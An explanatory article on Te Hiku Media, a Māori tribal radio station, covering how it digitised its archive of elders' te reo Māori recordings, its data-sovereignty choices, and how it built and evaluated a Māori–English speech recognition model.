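# Keoni Mahelona and Te Hiku Media's radio archive: digitising Māori elders' recordings for language AI

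## The radio station, its tribes and the elders it recorded

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station and media organisation in Kaitāia, a small town in the far north of New Zealand. Since 1990 its staff have recorded native speakers of te reo Māori, the country's Indigenous language, and built an archive of the recordings. Many of the speakers were elders (kaumātua), and a good number have since died. Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian engineer and the station's chief technology officer, has led the work to put the recordings online and build software that turns spoken Māori into text.

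Engineers value such a collection for a different reason than the tribe does. Speech software learns from very large numbers of examples, which do not exist for most Indigenous languages. The station's staff make this point in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), an article they published under the station's name. Hours of fluent, unscripted talk by people who grew up speaking the language are therefore rare. Peter-Lucas Jones, the chief executive, told the NZ Herald that the accuracy of the station's language tools depends on a meticulous data set and thirty years of collected Māori speech.

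The people on the tapes are relatives of the tribes that own the station. A learner whose family stopped speaking Māori two generations ago can hear how her own people talked. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona said the technical label for such languages, "low resourced", was insulting to a community that still has living native speakers. He proposed "under resourced" instead.

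### How the language lost its speakers

At the end of the nineteenth century most Māori still used te reo as their everyday language. Much of the pressure on it came through schools. Under the New Zealand Parliament's *Native Schools Act 1867*, a village school could receive a grant only if it taught English and gave its lessons in English "as far as practicable", with an exception for remote districts where the government could find no English teacher. A district got a new school under the Act only if the Māori men there petitioned for one and voted to share the cost. Many communities were keen for their children to learn English as a second language, according to the University of Auckland Library, and by 1879 there were 57 Native Schools. Later accounts often put the Act's funding condition more strongly. *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), a Pulitzer Center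 feature on Te Hiku Media, describes the Act as making English the only permitted language of instruction.

The harm came largely from how teachers enforced English. Some of the best evidence comes from elders who testified in 1985 to the Waitangi Tribunal, the standing commission that hears Māori claims against the Crown under the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. One of them, Sir James Henare, a northern elder and former commander of the Māori Battalion, had to go into the bush as a boy and cut the supplejack vine that his school then used to punish him for speaking Māori. When the Tribunal suggested that education officials would deny any such policy, he answered that in that case there had been "an extremely effective gentlemen's agreement". The Waitangi Tribunal (1986) concluded that the practice was at least widespread in the first quarter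 of the twentieth century. Hoskins and Tocker (2020) draw on former pupils' stories of punishment in Native Schools up to the 1970s.

Professor Bruce Biggs told the Tribunal that 90% of Māori schoolchildren could speak the language in 1913, 26% by 1953 and under 5% by 1975.

Punishment at school was only one cause of so steep a fall, as the Tribunal recognised. Adults who had suffered at school brought up their own children in English to spare them the same treatment. Then most Māori families moved to the cities, where an official policy of "pepper-potting" scattered their homes through the suburbs. Radio and television there were almost entirely in English. The Tribunal concluded that, if one had to name a single cause, it was that Māori no longer spoke the language at home.

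Parents had already begun to act on this. In 1982 a group at Waiwhetū, near Wellington, opened the first kōhanga reo, a preschool where the adults speak only Māori. Three years later there were 416, with more than 6,000 children. But parents told the Tribunal that the children lost their fluency within about six months of starting at an English-speaking primary school. Preschool alone could not sustain the language if children heard only English everywhere else, which is a large part of why campaigners cared so much about radio.

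### A treasure, and the airwaves to protect it

Huirangi Waikerepuru and Ngā Kaiwhakapūmau i te Reo, a Wellington language society, brought the decline of te reo before the Tribunal as claim WAI 11. Their case depended on the second article of the Treaty. In the English text, the Crown guarantees Māori possession of their lands, forests, fisheries and "other properties". The Māori text has *ō rātou taonga katoa*, which the scholar Hirini Moko Mead translated for the Tribunal as "all their valued customs and possessions". A taonga is a treasure, material or not, that its holders have a duty to protect and pass on. The Tribunal found that te reo was plainly a taonga. It also read "guarantee" as a duty to act, so the Crown could not meet its promise just by tolerating the language while it died out.

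The Tribunal made five recommendations in April 1986. They were not binding, and the government followed them to varying degrees, according to Te Tai's *The WAI11 claim*. Parliament made te reo an official language in 1987. A royal commission and a licensing tribunal were then considering broadcasting, so the Tribunal gave only a general view that the language should have a secure place on air.

In June 1990, as the government was moving to put radio frequencies out to tender, Sir Graham Latimer, who had sat on the WAI 11 panel, lodged claim WAI 150 for the New Zealand Māori Council. It asked the Crown to recognise and protect a Māori interest in the radio spectrum. The Tribunal recommended halting the tender and making FM frequencies available to Māori broadcasters in Auckland and Wellington. According to RNZ (2021), the state resisted, the Council went to the High Court, and the court agreed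 that the Crown had to do more for the language. From the early 1990s the government issued twenty-year licences on condition that local tribes ran the stations.

Without waiting for the courts, Ngā Kaiwhakapūmau i te Reo ran a Māori station in Wellington for two months in 1987 and put it on air permanently in April 1988, the first of its kind (Te Ara, *Agitating for Māori on air*). The station had no government funding in its first year, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Te Upoko o Te Ika*. Twenty-one stations belonging to iwi, the Māori tribes, followed between 1989 and 1994. Their licences require them to promote Māori language and culture to a mainly Māori audience (Te Ara, *Māori radio*). Waatea News (2026) describes the early stations as often underfunded and heavily reliant on their communities, but the network has lasted. *Iwi Radio*, from Te Māngai Pāho, the state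 agency that funds Māori broadcasting, lists 21 stations, including Te Hiku at 97.1 FM.

Mahelona's slides trace the station's origins through the Treaty, the Wai 11 and Wai 150 claims, and Wai 2224, a later claim over mobile phone spectrum. He says money from this 4G claim paid for the station's speech recognition research.

Treating a language as a taonga means looking after it. In a report on fishing in Muriwhenua, the Far North, the Tribunal held that a tribe controls its taonga for the benefit of its living members and those not yet born (quoted in a paper on Treaty principles by the claimant group Mokai Patea Claims, 2020). Māori call this care kaitiakitanga, which means guardianship on behalf of ancestors and descendants, as distinct from ownership. The word comes from *tiaki*, to guard or care for, and a kaitiaki is a guardian. Since the Resource Management Act 1991, New Zealanders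 have often understood kaitiakitanga as conservation. The station's staff also apply it to recordings, and they count the speakers, their genealogies and their relationships with the station as part of what they guard. The station's licence for sharing its data is based on kaitiakitanga and tikanga, which is Māori custom and the right way of doing things under it.

### Five tribes and one station

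The station, whose full name is Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika, dates from 10 December 1990. Te Hiku o Te Ika, "the tail of the fish", is the Far North; in Māori tradition the North Island is a great fish with its head at Wellington. Five iwi own the station collectively: Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. It is a charitable organisation, and its trustees represent the five tribes. Jones comes from four of them, according to the biography accompanying his talk *Ko Te Whakaruruhau o Ngā Reo Irirangi Māori* (2023), and has negotiated a Treaty settlement for Te Aupōuri. He works for the tribes and is a grandson of people recorded on the tapes.

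Jones credits the idea to women of an older generation. In a 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, he recalled that in the late 1980s "our grandmothers and aunts" did not want the language confined to academic study. The blogger kriskrug wrote up the talk in *How a Māori Radio Station Became an AI Pioneer*.

Statistics New Zealand told the station in 2021 that 84% of the members of the five tribes it serves lived outside the Far North. The region is isolated and poor. The Pulitzer Center feature suggests that this isolation protected its Māori community better than most. That may help explain how the station, which opened in 1990 after decades of decline in the language, could still find elders to interview who had grown up speaking Māori.

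### What the elders recorded

The archive grew out of ordinary broadcasting. One of its main sources is the programme *Te Hāora o te Reo*, "the hour of the language". Its principal host, Tūnganekore (Cissy) Midtgard, interviewed native-speaking kaumātua throughout the Far North. The conversations covered many topics, but Midtgard and the station mainly wanted listeners to hear *te reo o te kāinga*, the language of home, as the elders of the district spoke it.

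Staff also used tape recorders, and later video cameras, to record important community events, including the openings of ancestral meeting houses, discussions about founding Māori-language schools, and wānanga (gatherings for teaching and debate) hosted by elders such as Pā Henare Tate. The Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* also mentions songs. Together, the recordings cover a fairly wide range of language use, from relaxed talk with a familiar interviewer to public speech and argument. The speakers weren't reading a script into a microphone, as volunteers usually do when engineers collect speech for software.

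The oldest speaker named in published accounts is Raiha Moeroa, Jones's grandmother, who was born in the late nineteenth century. The Pulitzer Center feature describes her te reo as largely untouched by colonial influence. This is a journalist's judgement, but a believable one, since most Māori of her generation spoke te reo as their first language. She would have been about ninety or older when the station opened, so either she spoke on tape at a very great age or the recording is older than the station. In 2016 Jones began another round of interviews with native speakers in their nineties. They were born between about 1916 and 1926, and would have started school when teachers still punished children for speaking Māori.

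Such speakers offer, first of all, local speech that a textbook does not. Textbooks often teach one standard te reo, while each iwi has its own accent and its own idioms, which carry pieces of regional history. The station's mission statement commits it to the Māori "unique to the homelands" of the Far North, and when staff later published some interviews online, they marked and explained the phrases peculiar to the region. Other archivists also treat northern speech as distinct. Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, the national audiovisual archive, has a growing collection from the north, and *Voices of the Ancestors Preserved Through New Tai Tokerau Archive Collection* (Husband, 2026) names the region's "unique dialect" as one of the things that collection preserves. Learners can look up an idiom in print, but print can hardly convey an accent, so they have to hear it.

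The recordings also contain knowledge that the elders held in the language. In his NeurIPS talk, Jones described elders speaking in detail about every mountain and river, traditional medicine and navigation by the stars. His example was why a gatherer takes bark from a tree that faces the sun and not from one that doesn't. The evidence for this is weaker than for the dialect because it comes from kriskrug's notes on the talk, and "every" is probably an exaggeration. But the elders could talk about whatever they liked in the interviews, and elders with that freedom will often talk about the places they know and how to live there. Because of this knowledge, some of the tapes may also have commercial value unrelated to language. Jones told his audience that drug companies would want the medical material.

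### Keoni Mahelona

Mahelona is not Māori, but his family had gone through much the same loss. He grew up in Anahola, on the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi, in a house without electricity that his father had built by hand. His father longed to learn Hawaiian, which Mahelona's grandfather had not passed on. *Faces of the Diaspora*, a profile in the Hawaiian newspaper Ka Wai Ola, presents Mahelona as having inherited that longing.

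Mahelona studied mechanical engineering at Olin College in Massachusetts, and in 2009 went to Victoria University of Wellington on a Fulbright scholarship to work on computational nanotechnology. That year he met Jones at a barbecue, and they became partners. He finished a master's degree in physics in 2011 but could not find an engineering job, which he attributes partly to his race. He did yard work and photography instead.

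In 2012 Te Hiku Media hired Jones as general manager, and the couple moved north to the district where Jones had grown up. Mahelona had no post at the station at first. He milked cows and planted kūmara (sweet potatoes) on Jones's father's farm, and helped Jones work out what had gone wrong with the station's dismal finances. He also did research on water and started a company that lasted three months. Then he rebuilt the station's website, and in 2014 he joined the staff. For a time he was its entire technical team, which later grew to about ten people. The MacDiarmid Institute's *Keoni Mahelona and Te Reo Māori* (2018) still gave his job title as "Tech guy". He was chief technology officer in December 2025, when he gave an invited talk, *Te Hiku* (2025), at a NeurIPS event for Indigenous researchers.

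## Turning tapes into a digital archive

The station's elders agreed to go digital before Mahelona had a job there. On 30 May 2013 kaumātua and other native speakers met at Mahimaru Marae, a gathering place of Ngāi Takoto, one of the station's five tribes. They passed two resolutions, which Indigenous Business Review paraphrases as commitments to nurture the Māori spoken in the region and to use new technology so that it would survive. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* the station's staff credit the meeting with setting their digital course. The article takes its title from the station's vision statement, which the staff use to sum up the purpose the elders confirmed and translate as "living language transmitted intergenerationally".

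Television added some pressure to digitise. Te Hiku TV, which started in 2010, had to go entirely digital in 2013 because New Zealand was clearing its analogue television frequencies for 4G phones. According to Mahelona, the switchover also brought in money for programmes.

Jones wanted Māori who lived far from their relatives to be able to hear elders who had died, whenever they liked. The local tribes gave him permission to digitise the archive, according to the Pulitzer Center feature. Jones, Mahelona, Leoni and Suzanne Duncan, the station's chief operating officer, later wrote a paper on the same idea, "Ngā taonga tuku iho: Intergenerational transmission using archives" (2023), for the journal *Ethical Space*.

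It is not clear whether staff also went back to each speaker's family, which would have been slow. In Australia, Roy Barker is the custodian of 136 hours of tape that his grandfather Jimmie, the last first-language speaker of Muruwari, recorded in the early 1970s. Barker has to decide which passages to restrict. He got through about 40 hours in four years, according to *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora for language revival* (2022), and at that pace a thousand hours would take a century. Te Hiku's task was easier at first because many of its interviews had already been broadcast. The tapes of community meetings and wānanga are more sensitive, since a speaker there may have meant their words only for the people in the room.

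Leaving all the tapes on the shelf also risked losing the knowledge on them. The station's staff write that communities that fear exploitation often lock their knowledge away, sometimes from their own people, and then nobody passes it on.

### Copying tapes while they still play

Magnetic tape deteriorates. A cassette or VHS tape stores sound or pictures as a magnetic pattern in a thin coating on a plastic strip. Heat and damp break down the binder that holds the coating together, and a worn player can crease or scrape the tape. Because the recording is analogue, this damage causes hiss, dull sound or gaps, and copying it to a fresh tape adds more noise. A digital file can be copied exactly, so it is best to make one now, whatever state the tape is in. Manufacturers have also stopped making VHS players, and even a tape in good condition is useless without one.

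DV tapes, a camcorder format from the 1990s, already store video as digital data, so a technician can copy it without loss. But the data is on magnetic tape, so reading it still requires a working DV machine.

Other iwi stations had the same problem, and the national archive, Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, ran a programme to digitise their collections with money from Te Māngai Pāho. The archive's *Digital Archive Project returns Taonga to Tūranga iwi* (2017) describes one case. Staff digitised more than 354 hours of recordings from old reels, cassettes and CDs held by Tūranga FM in Gisborne. Some of the speakers had died by the time the archive returned the collection to the station, which could then share it with its three tribes and repackage it for broadcast.

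That arrangement requires a station to let its tapes leave the building. A later Ngā Taonga project, Rokirokitia, instead sent iwi and community workers kits for digitising audio cassettes and video tapes, and the originals went back to the tribe or family. Paul Meredith, the archive's chief executive, says in Waatea News' *Rokirokitia digital kit captures korero from past* (2023) that over two years the project saved material that might otherwise have been lost. One tape held a kaumātua speaking in 1969. Someone rang his son, who came in to listen and wept. The national archive, Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, also had a backlog, with much of its collection still on analogue formats when it published *nga kupu ake a nga tupuna*.

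Te Hiku's staff mention only in passing that by 2017 they had finished a project to digitise "thousands of hours of archived audio". They do not name the equipment, the cost or the people who did the work, and it is not clear whether the national programme handled any of the tapes. Te Rarawa, another of the station's five tribes, has described more fully how it built a separate archive for its own records. According to NZMS's *Celebrating Te Oha*, it planned to assess the physical material, rehouse it in conservation boxes, set up a digitisation facility, and train tribal staff to run the facility and write the catalogue entries.

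Cataloguing the recordings matters nearly as much as copying them, because nobody can find a grandmother's voice among hundreds of files named after tape numbers. Te Hiku labels the audio on its platform with the language, the speakers, the topics and a general description. Mahelona calls such audio "semi-labeled", meaning that the recording as a whole has been described but not transcribed. Staff did transcribe the annotated video interviews that they put online in 2017 under the name Te Reo o Te Kāinga, and found the work very slow.

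### What the archive holds

Mahelona gave an inventory in his 2022 slides. The playing times below are calculated from his counts, assuming each DV tape holds the standard hour.

| Material | Mahelona's count | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| VHS tapes | 50, of 90 minutes each | 75 hours |
| DV tapes | 600 | about 600 hours |
| Audio cassettes | "100s" | not given |
| All archive recordings | about 1,600 | not given |
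| Audio on the online platform since November 2014 | not given | 3,500 hours |

If each of the 1,600 recordings fills one tape, about 950 of them could be cassettes. Cassettes usually run for 60 or 90 minutes, which would put the whole archive between 1,600 and 2,100 hours, a good part of it video. The station's staff describe "thousands of hours" of audio, and The Spinoff and Indigenous Business Review repeat the figure, but it seems a little high for the tapes alone. The staff may have been counting other audio as well, or the inventory may be incomplete. Mahelona doesn't specify how many of the recordings had been digitised by 2022.

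In his slides, Mahelona lists the 3,500 hours under the online platform, separately from the archive tapes, and dates them from November 2014. This does not support the description of them as "audio from native speakers" in *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*, published by ITU News, from the United Nations telecommunications agency. Over the seven or eight years to his talk, the hours average about nine a week. That is ordinary output for a radio station, but implausibly high for interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori, few of whom were left. The platform also stored everything else the station made, and in those years staff were streaming performing arts contests, school speech competitions, sport and a visit by Prince Charles. The catalogue has a field for language, which suggests that not all of the audio is in Māori.

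Some of the 3,500 hours surely come from native speakers, perhaps a large share, but the figures don't show how much. It is also unsafe to combine the two collections into a total of 5,000 hours of elders, particularly as staff may have uploaded some of the old tapes to the platform after 2014. No later count appears to be public. A press report of Jones's talk in Melbourne in late 2025 still put the archive at "thousands of hours".

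### Why not YouTube?

The station's own platform, Te Whare Kōrero ("the house of talk"), opened in 2014, according to its staff. Indigenous Business Review dates it to 2013, but Mahelona's count begins in November 2014, which fits the later year better. In an early account on the website of the research centre Te Pūnaha Matatini, the station said that having its own system would also streamline the staff's work and leave them more time for Māori-language content. In 2014 the station ran its first live stream, at the request of the navigator and canoe builder Sir Hekenukumai Pūhipi, when the Hawaiian voyaging canoe Hōkūleʻa returned to New Zealand.

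Jones and Mahelona refused to put the recordings on YouTube or Facebook, although hosting there was free, because uploading would have given the companies a licence to use the recordings. Google's terms let it make derivative works from uploads, and the station's staff point out that this could include training speech software that Google then sells through its cloud service.

YouTube's terms also grant rights to other users. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) quotes a worldwide, royalty-free licence to "reproduce, distribute, prepare derivative works, display, and perform" posted content. The researchers had collected YouTube videos of Aboriginal people speaking, many of them about art and culture, and used them to write guidelines for transcribers, which they considered consistent with the licence. This was a mild use, and the guidelines contain no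 personal details. But a station that has promised to look after its elders' voices needs to be asked before others use them, and this reading of the licence doesn't require the uploader's permission.

The staff go further and argue that people who upload Indigenous data to these platforms are "ceding their rights" to it. This overstates the case, because the licence is non-exclusive. Te Hiku would have kept every right it had before except the practical power to say no, though losing that is serious for a guardian. The staff also object to Facebook gathering data about its users, who in this case would have been the elders' descendants.

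Copyright enforcement gave them another reason. Social media companies use software to detect copyrighted music and may cut off a live stream that contains it. This can happen to iwi stations, which play music all day, even though they hold licences to stream it. The staff accept that a platform needs the power to cut a stream when, for example, a white supremacist is broadcasting a mass killing, but they object to its use against a licensed radio station for playing a song.

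In his 2022 Te Hiku Media slides, Mahelona added that his community's stories "should not sit alongside videos of mass shootings". This argument probably came after the decision. The terms and policies that the staff cite also date from 2020 and 2021, so they are better evidence of why Te Hiku has stayed away than of what Jones and Mahelona had read in 2014. However, the Pulitzer Center feature reports that the licence worried them from the start.

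### The cost, and who it serves

Te Hiku's hosting costs are not public. Mahelona's slides list $15 million in funding among achievements in machine learning, so the figure doesn't show what the website costs. Disk space can't have been the main expense. DV video takes up about 13 gigabytes an hour, so 600 one-hour tapes would need some 8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Backups multiply that by two or three. The main cost is the staff needed to write the software, keep it secure and fix the stream when it fails, work that Mahelona at first did alone.

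However, the 84% of tribal members who live outside the Far North cannot pick up the station's FM signal at home, and an archive in Kaitāia is of little use to them unless it is online. This is a strong argument for digitising the tapes but a weaker one for building a platform, since YouTube already reaches Auckland and Sydney, and its recommendations might reach descendants who have never heard of Te Hiku. The station's answer is that iwi stations can use popular social media platforms to direct people to the recordings on their own sites.

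Indigenous Business Review reports that Māori families in New Zealand and abroad use Te Hiku's services every day to hear interviews and join ceremonies, but it gives no listener numbers.

At least in principle, Te Hiku could have avoided the technology companies without building its own platform, although the Pulitzer Center feature presents a home-made platform as the only alternative. Te Rarawa, which also wanted its members to be able to use its digitised records wherever they lived, bought an existing system, Recollect. A national institution can also put recordings online. Waatea News' *Northern Voices Preserved* reports that Ngā Taonga opened a Northland section in its online collection of ancestors' voices in 2026. For a tribe that mainly wants to store and show its records, either route is probably cheaper than building a platform. Te Hiku also needed live video and a place for each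 day's broadcasts, and its staff insisted on storage that they could maintain and protect themselves.

### One app for the tribal stations

Te Hiku could also share the software because it had built it. In May 2021 Te Whakaruruhau, the association of iwi stations, launched Whare Kōrero, a phone app that Te Hiku had developed. Listeners can hear any of the country's iwi stations live, play past programmes or watch streams of important events. The Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai notes in *Science* that the stations upload their own material (Kukutai (2024)). Te Hiku's staff say each station has "total control" over what listeners can access and how.

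Te Hiku's app removes most of the difficulty of refusing YouTube for a small station, which no longer has to find someone with Mahelona's skills. The station still has to trust Te Hiku, which both built the app and gave the assurance about control. That is easier than trusting Google, because the stations belong to the same association and a station manager with a complaint knows whom to call.

The app still depends partly on technology companies, because people open it on phones those companies design. In his slides, Mahelona complains about Apple's "walled garden", including its rules on browsers and sign-in. He advised other Indigenous communities to start a radio station, use open software and hardware, and keep their data off "free" platforms.

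## Transcribing the recordings and training speech recognition on them

Listeners could now play the elders' recordings from anywhere, but they could not search them or read along. In 2016, when Jones began interviewing speakers in their nineties, he wanted each interview to appear beside a transcript so that a learner could hover over an unfamiliar word and see its meaning. A version went online the next year as Te Reo o Te Kāinga, a set of annotated video interviews that staff had transcribed by hand.

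Few people could transcribe the recordings, because a transcriber has to follow an elder's accent, recognise expressions that have dropped out of use and spell them correctly. The archive has about 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers, according to Lee's article for the chipmaker Nvidia, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. If each hour took five hours to transcribe, one person would need about three years of full-time work, and someone else would still have to check the transcripts.

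Mahelona knew what voice assistants such as Siri could do, and he looked into having a computer transcribe the recordings. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. It learns from labelled audio, which is recordings paired with correct transcripts. The station had plenty of recordings but hardly any transcripts. Transcribing more of them would take time from the same few experts the software was supposed to relieve.

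The solution was to start with written text. Many learners who cannot transcribe an elder's speech can still read a Māori sentence aloud reasonably well. If volunteers record themselves reading prepared sentences, each recording already has a transcript, so no expert has to type one.

### Ten days of reading aloud

In 2018 the station won money for this from Ka Hao, a government fund for Māori language projects, and called the project Kōrero Māori. Staff first invited elders to the station to read phrases. Mahelona told Lee he wanted the elders' support and voices, "because that's the sort of content we want to transcribe". But these readings produced too little audio, and the software also had to be trained on the speech of children, middle-aged people and second-language learners.

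A few days after the project's public launch on Facebook, Mahelona told the Northern Advocate that 400 people had signed up but had recorded only one hour between them. He thought a good model would need about 200 hours.

The station then ran a competition to collect recordings. Its three leaders contacted as many Māori groups as they could, from performing arts troupes to canoe-racing teams, and offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most. In ten days, about 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours. One of them, the educator Te Mihinga Komene, read 4,000 phrases, or about six hours of audio if hers were of average length. The prize came to only $2 per participant, so it is unlikely to explain the turnout by itself. Komene told the Pulitzer Center that Te Hiku had promised to act as a guardian of the recordings while contributors kept ownership of their own audio.

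The first Māori speech recogniser was trained on recordings of volunteers reading sentences, and the archive was used for training and testing only later. Waatea News' *Papa Reo digital vision wins science fund backing* (2019) instead describes the foundation as more than 400 hours of tagged Māori-language programming. Te Hiku Media's own technical papers, which describe crowdsourced readings, are a better source on this point.

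Published totals for Kōrero Māori differ, most likely because people kept contributing after the competition, which ended with 310 hours. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues) puts the first model's training data at nearly 400 hours, whereas *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) attributes the first recogniser to the roughly 300 hours collected during the ten-day competition. The larger figure may describe a later round of training. By 2022 Mahelona counted 505 hours in clips averaging 6.6 seconds, or about 275,000 clips. That is about 75,000 more than the competition produced.

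Reviewers had listened to only 148 of the 505 hours by then. Mahelona also says 17% was "poor", for example because the reader mispronounced a word. If he means 17% of the reviewed audio, and the rest is similar, about 85 hours of the collection would be poor.

### From DeepSpeech to a bilingual model

The station trained its first model with DeepSpeech, open-source software from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. DeepSpeech uses a recurrent neural network, which processes short slices of sound in order and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. This first model was 86% accurate, according to the Pulitzer Center feature. The station brought in Dragonfly Data Science, a Wellington firm, to help build the speech tools, as described in Dragonfly's *Partnership for Papa Reo* (2019).

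The recogniser was good enough to speed up the transcription of the station's native-speaker recordings, and by 2020 the station was using it to do so. The station also built it into Kaituhi, an online tool that transcribes Māori audio and video.

The station had trained DeepSpeech only on Māori, but many people switch between Māori and English within a conversation, often within a sentence. For its second model, the station chose a Conformer from Nvidia's open-source NeMo toolkit and trained it from scratch on Māori and New Zealand English. A Conformer combines convolution, which detects patterns within a short stretch of sound, such as a consonant running into a vowel, with attention, which relates sounds that are far apart in the utterance. The model builds its transcripts from a set of 1,024 word pieces that covers both languages.

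Te Hiku's speech recognition model has 120 million parameters, the numbers that are set during training. OpenAI's Whisper, in the large versions that the station tested, has 1,550 million, and Meta's MMS has 1,000 million. Those models cover many languages and Te Hiku's covers only two, so the comparison slightly favours Te Hiku's. A small model also costs less to train. The station trains its models in Kaitāia on its own server, with eight Nvidia A100 processors, which it bought at half price. Staff named the machine Ōrongonui after the phase of the moon when they turned it on.

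The bilingual model came out in early 2023, according to *Data Science platform*, a page from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, which funds the work. In an update on that page, the station says the model is at least 50% more accurate in both languages than models from Meta and OpenAI, which probably means it made at most half as many errors.

Meanwhile, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, but they do not break down the total. If the archive has about 1,000 hours of native speakers, the elders can account for at most a fifth of the training data.

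### Labelling the elders' speech

Staff wanted usable transcripts from the newer models, but also a "native speaker sound", meaning the kind of language, rhythm and intonation that second-language learners would aspire to. Jones, Mahelona, Duncan and Leoni had described building a recogniser for this purpose in an earlier paper, "Kia tangata whenua: Artificial intelligence that grows from the land and people" (2023). Thousands of learners reading aloud could not supply that sound, so the station went back to transcribing its archive by hand.

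At first the transcribers had no agreed spelling. The station's language experts then wrote guidelines covering spelling, numbers, what counts as a verbatim transcript, and which references to consult for an unknown word. One person transcribes each recording and a senior language expert reviews it. If a passage is hard to make out, the two discuss what the speaker might have said and agree on a text. It helps that the staff know the archive well, including how the people in it are related.

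The transcribers also had to decide where to cut the recordings. Training uses clips of up to a minute, and each clip should hold one utterance. Elders tend to speak slowly, and software can mistake a pause for breath for the end of a sentence, so the transcribers ended a clip only when the speaker had finished the thought. Younger speakers leave hardly any gap between sentences. In interviews, people talk over each other, and many utterances are only a word or two long, such as *āe* ("yes").

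### Te Taumata, the station's own test

Engineers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They compare its transcript with the correct text, count the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the added words (insertions, I), and divide by the number of words in the correct text (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower score is better. The score depends heavily on the recordings, since one person reading clearly into a microphone is easier to transcribe than two friends talking at once.

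Te Hiku built its own test set, Te Taumata, from labelled archive and community recordings. It has 37 speakers, 23 of them men, and about ten and a half hours of audio. The part that matters most to the station, Native Sound, has four speakers born before 1930 who learned Māori in homes where little English was spoken. Staff chose some speakers who had been active in education, broadcasting or politics, and others who spoke the informal language of home. They talk about their childhoods, going to war, and forgotten plants that people once used for pain.

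The contemporary Māori part covers people who learned the language as children, for instance through immersion schooling, and people who learned it later. Duncan and colleagues describe three men and three women in this part. The published numbers add up to 37 speakers only if there were six of each kind, which would leave one woman among the four elders. Eight more people speak New Zealand English. The remaining 13, ten of them men, switch between languages. Staff found that kind of speech mainly in recordings of community meetings and gatherings on marae, where men did most of the talking.

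The recogniser's word error rate (WER) has fallen from 27% in the first version to 10%. Someone correcting a 1,000-word draft transcript now has about 100 errors to fix instead of 270. The first model was also reported to be 86% accurate, which would normally mean a WER of 14% rather than 27%. The most likely explanation is that the 86% came from a test on read sentences, which are easier to recognise than interviews.

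As the score on Native Sound improved, Duncan and colleagues saw a slight decline on bilingual speech and on contemporary speakers who had grown up with Māori. They accepted this because their community puts the elders' sound first. That choice is reasonable for opening up the archive, but it disadvantages younger speakers and learners, who are the people most likely to talk to a phone in Māori.

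### A lower error rate and a worse transcript

Before releasing a model, the station checks its word error rate (WER) and has two or three language specialists read the transcripts and then discuss them with the engineers. Leoni and colleagues describe a case in which this review stopped a release.

One version of the model dropped text when a second person started speaking and resumed when the first speaker returned. To measure the fault, the specialists made an hour-long test from a regional news programme in which a presenter introduces interview clips. They ran the programme's four-minute items through the model whole, then again in pieces of under a minute. The engineers then made extra training examples by joining clips from different speakers. A model trained with these examples lost less text and had a lower word error rate.

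The specialists noticed that the new model, unlike earlier ones, misspelled words spoken in the northern accent. Native speakers in Northland often pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, though the spelling stays the same. The new model sometimes transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which is gibberish. It also confused two common words, *ko* and *kua*. Staff were willing to release a model that confused *ko* and *kua*, since either word gave a grammatical sentence, but not one that garbled the speech of the tribes they answer to.

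They suspected that the problem came from 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, because an *h* sound in English is usually just an *h*. To fix it, they added about 90 hours of Kōrero Māori readings in many regional accents from around the country, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This fixed the problem well enough for release and lowered the WER further. Because they added both at once, it is hard to know which one helped, or whether the English had caused the problem. They could not have used WER alone to decide whether to release the model, because it gives *haka mua* the same weight as a harmless error.

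### Why the score on FLEURS got worse

The station could instead have used FLEURS, a public test that covers about a hundred languages, including Māori. In its recordings, people read sentences translated from Wikipedia.

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori) |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

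Duncan and colleagues marked the Māori text as they would a student's work, and it did badly. It has misplaced macrons (the bars over long vowels) and follows English grammar. For heavy traffic the translator chose *taumaha*, which describes a heavy object or a heavy heart. Māori people come up four times, always in connection with their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago. Two of the four readers have poor pronunciation, and some recordings do not match their text. One sentence begins like this:

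| Text | I | ētahi | wā | ka | tino | hiahia | te | kaiako | kia | haere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | E | ētahi | wā | kia | tino | haehae | kē | kaiako | ki | haere |

The reader gets five of these ten words wrong, including *hiahia* ("want"), which becomes *haehae* ("slash"). A recogniser that transcribed exactly what the reader said would have five substitutions, a WER of 50%. The next five words match, so the WER falls to 33% over the fifteen words printed in the paper. Another recogniser could get a lower WER by ignoring the recording and guessing the intended sentence.

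As Te Hiku's model improved on Native Sound, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. The station attributes this to FLEURS having no speech like the elders', which makes it the wrong test. Misread sentences in FLEURS may also have contributed, since a model loses points on them for transcribing what the speaker actually said. But the general poor quality of FLEURS cannot explain the decline, because the test did not change between versions of the model. The model may also have become better at the station's own kind of recording and worse at others.

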